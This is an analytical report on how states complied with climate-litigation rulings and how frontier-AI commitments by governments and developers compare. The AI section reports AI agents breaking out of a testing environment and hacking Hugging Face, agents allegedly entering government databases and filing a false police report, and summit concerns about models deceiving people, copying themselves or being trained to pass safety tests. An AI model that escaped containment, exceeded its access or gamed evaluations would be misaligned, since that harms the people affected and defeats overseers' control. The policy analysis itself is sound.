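International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* lists the main measures the Dutch state took after losing. The government ordered the Hemweg coal power station to close by 23 December 2019 instead of in 2024. Parliament passed a law to phase out coal power and extended the waste disposal tax to imported waste. In March 2020 the government doubled that year's budget for green energy subsidies from €2 billion to €4 billion, explicitly to help meet the court's target. Parliament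 also capped emissions from the remaining coal plants for 2022 to 2024, but the government lifted the cap in June 2022, when Russia was cutting gas supplies to Europe.

Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25.5 percent below their 1990 level (Lozada Gomez and Çalı, *From Litigation to Implementation*, Bonavero Institute of Human Rights, Oxford, 2025). The State therefore exceeded the 25 percent cut the court had ordered by half a percentage point, or about 1.1 million tonnes. Lockdowns reduced traffic and industrial output that year, which could easily account for so small a margin. Emissions rose in 2021, leaving the cut below 25 percent, and high gas prices pushed them down from 2022. These later changes are weak evidence of the ruling's effect because it set a level for 2020 only.

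The legal scholar Benoît Mayer examined the ruling's contribution in a 2023 article. Drawing on his work, Lozada Gomez and Çalı describe emergency measures taken close to the deadline and warn that short-term targets can encourage "shortcut" compliance at the expense of long-term goals. The waste tax shows how this can happen. Dutch emissions fall when foreign waste stops arriving, but the climate gains nothing if another country burns it instead. The additional subsidy money, by contrast, probably did more for later years than for the court's target, because a wind farm approved in March 2020 was unlikely to be running by December.

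Lozada Gomez and Çalı say the State rushed because it had only a year between the Supreme Court's ruling and the deadline. This explanation understates the State's responsibility, because the State had known the figure since 2015.

The ruling clearly led to some of these measures, because ministers said so at the time. Its effect on emissions is much less certain. The actual cut in emissions was within the range official forecasters had expected before the government announced its package, so the country might have reached 25 percent without the ruling, especially given the pandemic.

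### Germany: stricter targets, then looser enforcement

The German parliament amended its climate act on 24 June 2021, a year and a half before the court's deadline. According to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*, the amendment moved the target date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045, raised the required emissions cut for 2030 from 55 to 65 percent and added an 88 percent cut for 2040. This lowered the emissions allowed in 2030 from 45 to 35 percent of the 1990 total, a reduction of more than a fifth.

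The judges had upheld the 55 percent target, so parliament did not have to raise it to 65 percent. It did so partly for political reasons. Ministers welcomed the ruling, some saw it as a way to build support for steeper cuts, and a federal election was due that September. The European Union had also agreed in April 2021 to raise its own 2030 target from 40 to 55 percent, which would have obliged Germany to do more in any case. The ruling probably explains the speed of the amendment better than the size of the new target.

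Three years later parliament loosened the enforcement rules, so that only total emissions now count. If transport emits too much, the transport minister no longer has to respond as long as other sectors make up for it. The change is defensible, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a car or a steelworks, and some tonnes are cheaper to avoid than others. But people keep cars and boilers for many years, so if the government postpones action on them, later restrictions may have to be abrupt, which the constitutional judges wanted parliament to prevent.

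Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens, including Luisa Neubauer from the first case, have filed a new constitutional complaint against the 2024 amendment. This complaint will be harder to win than the first because the act still contains national targets for 2030 and 2040. The complainants cannot point to years without targets, so they have to show that weaker enforcement itself moves too much of the burden into the future.

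### South Korea: a new target without a new law

In November 2025 the South Korean government adopted a target of cutting emissions by 53 to 61 percent from 2018 levels by 2035. The lower figure is almost exactly the cut needed by 2035 if emissions fell in a straight line from 2018 to zero in 2050, since 17 of those 32 years will have passed. The two figures differ by nearly 60 million tonnes a year, so it matters a great deal which one the government treats as binding.

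This target does not fix the defects the Constitutional Court found, because it covers only one of the nineteen years without a target and the government set it, not the legislature. International IDEA still listed the case as in progress two months after the deadline of 28 February 2026, which suggests that the legislature missed it.

The defective provision also contains the 2030 target, so if a missed deadline causes the provision to lapse, the country will have a weaker law than it had before the complainants won.

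### Switzerland: the government says it has finished

Both houses of the Swiss parliament adopted declarations in 2024 accusing the European Court of Human Rights of "judicial activism". The right-wing Swiss People's Party wanted to leave the European Convention on Human Rights but lacked majority support, according to Heri's *Implementing KlimaSeniorinnen* (2025). On 28 August 2024 the government said it remained committed to the Convention but that Switzerland already met the *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment's requirements on climate policy. It also opposed giving associations wider standing in climate cases.

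The government relied mainly on the revised CO₂ Act, which parliament had passed shortly before the judgment and which closed the gap in Swiss targets. International IDEA notes that the other main climate laws the government cited also predate the ruling, though they came into force later. Switzerland could fairly say that it had closed the gap, but these laws were not a response to the judgment.

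The government's carbon budget was harder to defend. As Pranav Ganesan explains in a comment on EJIL: Talk!'s *Watch this space, Take 2* (2025), the government simply added up the emissions its existing targets allow, which came to about 660 million tonnes of greenhouse gases for 2020 to 2050.

### How the Committee of Ministers supervises a judgment

Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind the state concerned. The Committee of Ministers, on which all 46 member states sit, supervises how the state carries them out. The government first files either an action plan, which describes what it intends to do, or an action report, which states that it has already done what the judgment requires and in effect asks the Committee to close the case. Switzerland filed an action report in October 2024.

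Applicants, campaign groups and national human rights institutions can then send in their own assessments. The Committee discusses the case at one of its regular human rights meetings and adopts a decision, usually with questions for the government. It closes the case with a final resolution once it considers that the state has taken all necessary measures.

In its first decision on the European Court of Human Rights judgment, on 6 March 2025, the Committee of Ministers accepted that Switzerland had filled the gaps in its legislation. But it asked the government to show that its method relied on a quantified limit on national emissions. The Swiss justice ministry told Swissinfo that such requests were standard practice (*European court climate ruling*, 2025).

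The Committee's second decision on the European Court of Human Rights judgment, on 17 September 2025, went further in Switzerland's favour. The Committee "strongly welcomed" the Swiss legal framework, raised no objection to the Swiss method of quantifying emissions and stopped examining adaptation and public participation. The remaining questions were whether Switzerland would carry out its policy and whether its courts would hear climate cases. The Committee also invited the government to consider setting up an independent national body to monitor climate policy.

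Six weeks later Reto Burkard, the head of climate policy at the Swiss environment office, told a conference in Bern that "we will miss our 2030 climate targets – and massively so". The association behind the case, KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, sent press reports of his remarks to the Committee. Switzerland planned to make about a third of its cuts, 34 million tonnes, by paying for reductions abroad. By then it had obtained certificates for 13,649 tonnes, or 0.04 percent of that amount.

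On 30 September 2026 the Swiss government told the Committee that it would not set up an independent climate council. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) describes this as part of a pattern of resistance that began with the judgment. The refusal alone does not breach the judgment, because the Committee had only invited Switzerland to consider setting one up. But it left the Committee without an independent source on whether Swiss policy was working.

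The Committee again kept the case open in a decision published on 4 December 2026. It noted "certain risks" that Switzerland would not fully meet its 2030 target and asked for updated information, according to Boursorama's *La Suisse à nouveau épinglée pour inaction climatique*. Greenpeace Schweiz's *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (2026) adds that the government must explain how it will monitor its policy without a climate council. The Committee will return to the case by December 2027.

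### What happens to a state that refuses

The Committee can repeatedly put a case on its agenda, adopt an interim resolution expressing concern, or refer a question of interpretation back to the court. Interim resolutions are fairly rare. At its June 2026 meeting, the Committee adopted 42 decisions concerning 24 states but one interim resolution, according to the Council of Europe's *Implementing the European Court's judgments* (2026).

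As a last resort, the Committee can vote by a two-thirds majority to ask the court whether a state has failed to comply. The court cannot impose a fine in these proceedings. If it finds a failure, it sends the case back to the Committee, which can ultimately suspend or expel the state from the Council of Europe. The Committee has used this procedure against Azerbaijan and Turkey, which had both kept government critics in prison. Heri thinks the Committee is unlikely to use it against Switzerland, and it would be a strange response to a country that files its reports on time and has a net zero law.

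The pressure on a state like Switzerland is therefore mostly questions and publicity. The supervisors also have reason to be lenient, because they represent governments that could face the same claim, several of which might struggle to justify their own emissions targets. Simon Moutquin of Greenpeace Switzerland told AFP that Switzerland lost mainly because its applicants had already taken their case through all the national courts, and not necessarily because its climate policy was worse than its neighbours'.

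The Committee has also avoided the most difficult question, which is how to calculate a national carbon budget. According to the association, the Committee's secretariat said in 2025 that the Committee was not in a position to settle it. For now, nobody is deciding whether the Swiss figure is good enough. A Swiss court could take up that question in a new case, so the Committee's questions about access to court matter more than they may appear to.

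### Laws to block future claims

Some legislators want to stop climate claims before anyone wins them. Setzer and Higham describe three such efforts, all of which would protect companies. New Zealand plans a law to stop claims like Michael Smith's against Fonterra. In the United States, the Stop the Climate Shakedowns Act, a 2026 bill, would end pending climate cases against companies and prevent states from making large emitters help pay for adaptation. Bavaria has proposed similar legislation in Germany, but it would need the federal parliament's support because civil liability is mainly governed by federal law.

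Such a shield can work because most claims against companies rely on ordinary private law, which a legislature can change. New Zealand's courts cannot strike down an act of parliament, so a clearly worded statute could end Smith's case before the trial. Elected politicians can reasonably argue that they should decide who pays for climate damage, but the argument would be more persuasive if these proposals created another way to compensate people who have lost homes or harvests, instead of only closing the courts to them.

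The same method would not have worked for the Dutch or German governments, because they lost under rules that rank above ordinary statutes. A government in that position has to change the higher rule, persuade the court to read it more narrowly or, if the rule comes from a treaty, leave the treaty. The Swiss government is seeking a narrower reading. It supports a parliamentary proposal to bind the European Court of Human Rights to a textual reading of the Convention, which would make another judgment like *KlimaSeniorinnen* much less likely.

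### Separating a ruling's effect from other causes

Anyone can check whether a parliament has changed a law by reading the new statute, noting its date and comparing it with the judgment. Emissions figures, by contrast, appear months after the year ends, statisticians revise them, and the weather, fuel prices and economic growth all affect them. A parliament also controls its own legislation, but it can only influence how much people drive or heat their homes.

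This helps explain why the German ruling has a good reputation for compliance. International IDEA rates both *Neubauer* and *Urgenda* as implemented, but the German rating reflects the passage of a law, while the Dutch one reflects a fall in emissions to a set level in a set year. By the Dutch standard, it is too early to tell whether Germany has complied, although official projections show it missing the new 2040 target.

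Even when a law or an emissions figure changes, something other than the ruling may have caused it.

| Ruling | Response | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda* | 25.5 percent cut in 2020 | Pandemic; policies already planned |
| *Neubauer* | Stricter climate act, June 2021 | Higher EU target; coming election |
| South Korean ruling | Target for 2035, November 2025 | New Paris pledge due that year from every party |
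| *KlimaSeniorinnen* | Revised CO₂ Act, in force January 2025 | Parliament passed it before the judgment |

The timing of a measure can rule out a court judgment as its cause, as it does for the Swiss act, but it cannot prove that the judgment caused it, because the government may have been about to act anyway. Official documents are better evidence. The Dutch minister cited the ruling when he announced the coal and waste measures, although a minister may also blame a court to avoid criticism for an unpopular decision.

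A forecast made before the new measures can help estimate how many tonnes of emissions they cut, but only if the measures change emissions by more than the forecast's margin of error. The Dutch measures probably did not. A researcher could also compare the losing country with similar countries where nobody sued. If Moutquin is right that Switzerland's policy was not unusually weak, its neighbours would be a sensible comparison.

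### Which kinds of order worked better

Lozada Gomez and Çalı sort the remedies in rights-based climate cases into four groups, which they do not rank by success. Orders can make a government carry out a policy it already has, make it set a target, create a body to oversee the work, or give affected people access to courts or a say in decisions. The researchers find that results depend heavily on the country's institutions, its politics and the design of the order, and that a ruling may have little effect until a different government takes office.

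They do prefer orders that set a clear result and a deadline, leave the means to the government and provide for someone to check progress along the way. They think an order also has to match what the responsible officials can do. They criticise the Colombian order because regional authorities lacked the expertise to control deforestation, and they praise the French courts for calling the government back to account for its progress.

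An Indian case shows the danger of a court ordering a specific measure. In 2021 India's Supreme Court tried to protect the great Indian bustard, an endangered bird, by restricting overhead power lines across a vast area and requiring existing lines to go underground within a year. The area held much of the country's potential for solar and wind power, so the order obstructed the move away from fossil fuels. The court changed it in 2024. If the judges had set a goal for protecting the birds and left the method open, the government could have looked for a way to meet it without obstructing solar and wind power.

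Lozada Gomez and Çalı describe an emerging "gold standard" for emissions cases and cite *Urgenda*, *Neubauer* and the South Korean ruling as its sources. Compliance with those three rulings has been mixed. The Dutch government met its target partly through shortcuts. South Korea's parliament had a clear deadline and free choice of means, as the two researchers recommend, but apparently did not act in time. Their principles are sensible, but the evidence for them comes from a few cases with very different politics.

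The evidence most strongly supports checking progress before the final deadline. The *Urgenda* order set one target for one date, so the State could delay for years without missing a deadline. If the court had also required a certain cut by 2018, the slow start would have breached the order while there was still time to build wind farms.

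## What governments and developers have promised on frontier AI

The climate court orders that outsiders could check named a government, a level and a date. Switzerland's 2021 pledge under the Paris Agreement had all three. No treaty requires governments to file such pledges on frontier AI, and most promises by governments and developers lack a level, a date or both.

### Summit declarations

In November 2023, representatives of 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. Their joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but its commitments are much milder. It uses the verb "resolve" four times, always about cooperation, research or dialogue. It gives developers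 "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encourages them to be open about how they manage dangerous capabilities. It comes closest to promising regulation in an agenda item on "building respective risk-based policies", which each country may approach in its own way.

Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative were more specific in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China had joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not join this statement. The severe risks the ministers described were that a model might meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

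The ministers did not say how much help is "meaningful". They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit. That summit, held in Paris in February 2025, produced no agreed thresholds. It would be hard to call this a broken promise, since the ministers had only hoped to have proposals ready by then.

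The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described the outcome more strongly than the ministers' statement did, announcing that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks". In the statement, the ministers used "committed" only for supporting innovation, promoting AI education and advancing the technology, and not in the part on safety.

The next government meeting of this kind was the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, which also ended in a non-binding declaration. The American delegation promoted AI exports and "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United States is home to most of the leading developers, so its refusal matters more than most countries' would. No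 summit text on AI contains a figure that later summits could repeat, as climate conferences did with the range used in *Urgenda*.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Once in government, it softened this to a pledge to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans. Ministers gave no date, and their AI update of September 2026 listed no such bill.

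In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported. The government did table a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that month. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Even if Parliament passes the clause, ministers may choose not to use the power, so it falls short of what the manifesto promised.

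The bill's most precise duty would require essential services and their suppliers to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The Prime Minister's Office described it on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, where Prime Minister Andy Burnham also proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He wants other governments to agree that humans must be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers must report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, and AI must serve good purposes.

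Burnham told a parliamentary committee that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He is aiming for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards earlier. If a bill waits for that summit, it will come more than three years after the 2024 King's Speech. The government can say that it is still seeking the appropriate legislation, because the speech's wording allows almost any delay.

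### An American order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was much more specific. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. It also gave federal agencies deadlines counted in days.

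President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the Biden policies "overreaching and harmful". That week he signed a new order directing agencies to draw up a different plan, according to The Conference Board's *Policy Alert* (2025). The most precise government promise in this field therefore lasted less than fifteen months, and the president could end it without a vote in the legislature.

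In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system in which the government examines frontier models before their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI both called the order an important step (Fortune, 2026). On 4 August officials went through the evaluation framework with several companies, but the White House would not publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates was still asking for its release on 9 September. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether anyone is following the framework.

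### What developers told governments

Developers have made more definite promises than governments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to the commitments at the summit, and that others had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable". If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all".

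That last promise is stronger than anything in the statement ministers issued the next day. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can raise them and accept more risk without breaking the promise. The commitments are also expressly voluntary, and companies may change their approach if they do so openly and give reasons.

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed that pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could make the change without anyone else's consent because it had written the pledge itself. A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful rival carries on, which is close to the market-substitution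 argument that helped Shell. However, competition was an obvious problem in 2023 too, and a pledge that lapses once competitors catch up protects the public least when developers are under the most pressure to hurry.

Developers may also fail to keep promises they haven't changed. Four developers agreed around the Bletchley summit to let the British government's AI safety institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not given the agreed access by late April 2024. An ITPro article from October 2026 says the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, "has once again been given access" to major American models.

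### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The page-long text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, describes four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor will then assess the same controls, and an independent board committee will oversee everything. The signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. They added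 only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

Some of this is easy to check, such as whether a company has an outside auditor, but the standard the auditor applies is weak. Auditors are to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so lax controls would pass if they worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. In MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall says that it lets companies "define what counts as safety". The same article adds that the accord sets no consequences for breaches. Trump called it "morally binding", and the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)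 that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

The accord had no deadlines until administration officials met the companies on 3 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's account of the dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December 2026. They "committed" to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by that date to review compliance. These dates make the accord considerably more precise than it was in September, but they come from a government statement, not the text that the executives signed.

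### Laws that already impose duties

The European Union's AI Act is the main binding law on frontier models. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and mitigate those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

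South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of systems above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations by decree. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year on fines.

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention uses "shall" where the summit declarations used "resolve", so states that join must adopt measures to assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Signing alone does not make a state a party, and the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. It lets governments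 choose how to deal with private companies and exempts national security activities.

### How the promises compare with a climate pledge

The table grades each text by its wording and its legal form.

| Text | Measurable content | Date | Who must act | Legal form and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss climate pledge, 2021 | 50% cut from 1990 levels | 2030 | Switzerland | Pledge required by treaty |
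| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | None for safety measures | Governments jointly | Political declaration |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Risks described, thresholds left open | February 2025, for proposals only | Governments jointly | Political statement; no thresholds agreed in Paris |
| British promise to legislate, 2024 | A law on the most powerful models | None | UK government | Political promise; no bill by December 2026 |
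| US executive order, 2023 | Reporting above 10²⁶ operations | Deadlines in days | Agencies and developers | Binding order; revoked January 2025 |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | A published framework; company sets the thresholds | February 2025, for the framework | Each signatory | Voluntary |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Auditor, internal team, board committee | December 2026 and January 2027, added later | Six companies | Voluntary |
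| EU AI Act | Testing and reporting duties, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | August 2025 | Developers | Binding law |
| South Korean AI Basic Act | Risk management above 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | Developers | Binding law; small fines, grace period |
| Council of Europe convention | None | None | States that ratify | Treaty; needs five ratifications to take effect |

The Swiss pledge sets a limit on emissions, whereas the computing thresholds in the AI laws determine which developers have duties. The thresholds don't limit how dangerous a model may be, and a developer doesn't break the law by exceeding them. The European and South Korean laws require developers to reduce risks but don't specify by how much.

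One reason is that AI has no equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide, a unit that every government counts in roughly the same way. A government could still make a measurable promise, such as barring the release after 2027 of any model that breaks into outside computer systems in more than one in a thousand runs of a named official test. Anyone with the test results could then check whether the government had kept the promise. But developers would have an incentive to train their models to pass that test, and officials would have to keep replacing it as models improved.

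Climate and AI promises also differ in how they are renewed. Under the Paris Agreement, countries submit new climate targets every five years, and their earlier targets stay on record. If Britain never writes its promised AI bill, or Anthropic removes a pledge, no international body will ask for a replacement.

The AI promises are simpler than climate commitments in one respect, because they need not raise the question of fair shares. A developer that promises to test its own models before release does not depend on others to keep that promise.

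## Whether a court could enforce a frontier AI promise

A court can hold a developer to a promise to test its models only under a binding rule, even if the developer could keep the promise without help. The same is true of a government that has promised to regulate developers. The best-known lawsuits over frontier AI are against developers, and none of the plaintiffs is asking a judge to make a government keep such a promise. The Dutch claim discussed below is therefore hypothetical, and its prospects are an inference from the climate cases. The judgments and pending lawsuits discussed alongside it are real.

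### Judges have limited governments' own use of AI

In February 2020 the Hague District Court held that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Authorities used SyRI to combine personal data from many public bodies and flag people for investigation, and the State would not disclose how the system calculated the risk of fraud. The court reasoned that outsiders could not check whether the intrusion into people's privacy was justified, and it declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

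Six months later the English Court of Appeal ruled for Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also not properly checked whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the judges said this did not relieve the police of their own duty to check.

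Both cases concerned what the state itself did to people. A state must justify its own interference with privacy, so the claimants did not have to show how much protection from somebody else would be enough. Neither court ordered the government to regulate AI developers. The rulings are more useful as examples of how judges can deal with unfamiliar technology, by asking what the authority has checked and disclosed.

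India's Supreme Court was more reluctant. On 13 August 2026 it declined to set guidelines for the government's use of AI (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*). The petitioner, Narendra Kumar Goswami, had also asked for a list of the high-risk systems that ministries use in areas such as welfare and policing. According to The Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Asks Centre To Consider Plea Flagging 'High-Risk' AI*, the judges replied, "We are not the experts", and left the matter to the government without ruling on the merits. Goswami wanted rules for a whole government, while the Dutch and British claimants each challenged one system under an existing law, and that difference probably matters as much as the technical difficulty.

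### Standing and a legal duty

Suppose a Dutch association sues the State over frontier AI. The Netherlands endorsed the Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024, in which governments planned to work on thresholds for severe AI risks, but the country has set none. The association asks for national thresholds or, failing that, a published plan for dealing with those risks.

Standing is the easiest requirement to meet. Dutch law lets an association represent residents' interests, as Urgenda did, and an AI-assisted attack on the power grid would threaten residents in general. The State could argue that the harm is too hypothetical to give anyone standing, but a Dutch judge would probably consider that objection later, when deciding whether a duty exists.

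The association would find it harder to continue in Strasbourg. The European Court of Human Rights designed its rule on associations for climate change and declined to extend it to the associations in *Cannavacciuolo*, the Italian waste case. It would therefore be sensible to add individual claimants, such as patients who depend on a hospital's computer systems.

The Seoul statement is not binding, so the association would rely on the rights to life and private life in Articles 2 and 8. In the closest scholarly proposal, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They expect claimants to test this argument before human rights bodies, as climate claimants have done. They reason that states must act on grave threats to life whatever their source, and that the precautionary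 principle requires states to act before scientists are certain. The duty would include assessing the danger continuously and passing laws on the licensing, operation and supervision of the dangerous activity.

The precedents Druzin and colleagues cite are weaker than their conclusion requires. The Strasbourg cases they rely on involved physical dangers close to people's homes, such as mudslides, a rubbish tip and a reservoir. They also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead but found no violation of the right to life. They themselves describe a weaker reading of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty allows a state to regulate but does not oblige it to.

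The Dutch State would rely on that weaker reading. It could also cite the law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote. He argues that AI's benefits are certain while nobody has established an existential risk, so regulators should wait until they know more. The association's best answer is the broad reading of an "immediate" risk in *Urgenda*. But the State had conceded the danger of climate change in that case, and it would not have to concede much about the danger of AI.

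### Whether the 2026 incidents make the danger foreseeable

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that OpenAI later called this a "warning shot" and said agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Four American nonprofits have since sued five developers. In their announcement, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, they allege that agents also gained unauthorised access to government databases and submitted a false police report.

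Governments know about these events and could hardly claim in court that nobody had told them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the European Union's AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both. *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (Katanich, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned in September that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk" and called for independent checks and agreed limits.

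The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can enter outside systems without being instructed to, so it is foreseeable that one will disrupt a hospital or a water company. Warnings that AI is likely to kill very large numbers of people go beyond what the attack shows and are still forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, but this is a personal estimate of a loosely defined outcome.

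Anthropic's filing with the US financial regulator on 10 November is better evidence. According to Athrappully, the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies can be liable for what they tell investors, so they word their filings more carefully than executives speak in interviews. But the filing is about how large the damage could be, and companies also have a legal incentive to list every conceivable danger.

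The association should therefore base its claim on attacks on essential services and leave out extinction. The claim would then resemble *Tătar*, the cyanide case, more than the failed complaint about a phone mast, where the danger was in doubt. The State's best reply, though it weakens with each new incident, is that the Hugging Face attack began in a developer's test, and that the developer disclosed its role and investigated.

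### The missing number

A court also needs a standard for deciding whether the State has done enough. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. More than 100 experts contributed to it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They agreed that criminals and state-linked hackers already use AI in cyberattacks, and that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. They noted that several developers had added safeguards because those companies could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons. They reported that experts disagree widely about whether humans might lose control of AI.

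The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members assess existing research and report to governments every year, and their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Bengio's group likewise recommends no particular policy. So the two bodies agree that AI's risks are serious enough to need regular independent assessment, but neither is responsible for deciding how much risk a country should accept.

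Governments are also less committed to these findings than to the IPCC's, because they only nominated advisers to Bengio's report and the writers controlled the text. Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity. A Dutch minister could dispute a finding without contradicting anything Dutch delegates had approved.

Even if everyone agreed on the danger, they would still have no figure like a carbon budget, because nothing measurable about AI tracks the harm it may cause as closely as total emissions track warming. Regulators can count the computing operations used to train a model, but a later model trained with fewer operations may be more dangerous, and better safeguards can make a model safer without changing the count.

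Testing provides limited help. Suppose officials run a model 1,000 times and it never breaks into an outside system. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). If customers gave it a million similar tasks a day, it could break into outside systems up to 3,000 times daily. A larger test would narrow the range, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

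Politicians can choose a tolerable level of risk without a scientific consensus on the right one. Dutch flood law, for example, aims to limit each resident's chance of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 a year by 2050. Engineers can use river levels and the strength of the dykes to estimate whether the dykes meet that standard, but nobody has comparable data for AI.

Anthropic's draft bill would allow restrictions on a model that poses a foreseeable and direct threat to life, limb or property, according to *Правозащитники потребовали через суд остановить разработку продвинутого ИИ*, an article in the Russian trade publication Sostav. The threat must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These thresholds define how severe the harm must be, but not how likely it must be before the state steps in.

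Druzin and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof, so that developers could not sell a product until they fully understood its potential dangers. Developers hold most of the relevant information, which supports the proposal. But someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the reasoning they borrow comes from a judge's dissent in a 1995 case about nuclear tests.

The association's best argument is that the State needs a threshold, whatever its level. It can use the common ground method to argue that 27 countries and the EU recognised the need for thresholds, and that a state without one cannot know whether its policy is adequate. The *KlimaSeniorinnen* judges objected to a similar gap in Swiss law. The State can fairly reply that the ministers only planned to develop proposals together, and that the Swiss gap was in national legislation while this one is in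 a political statement.

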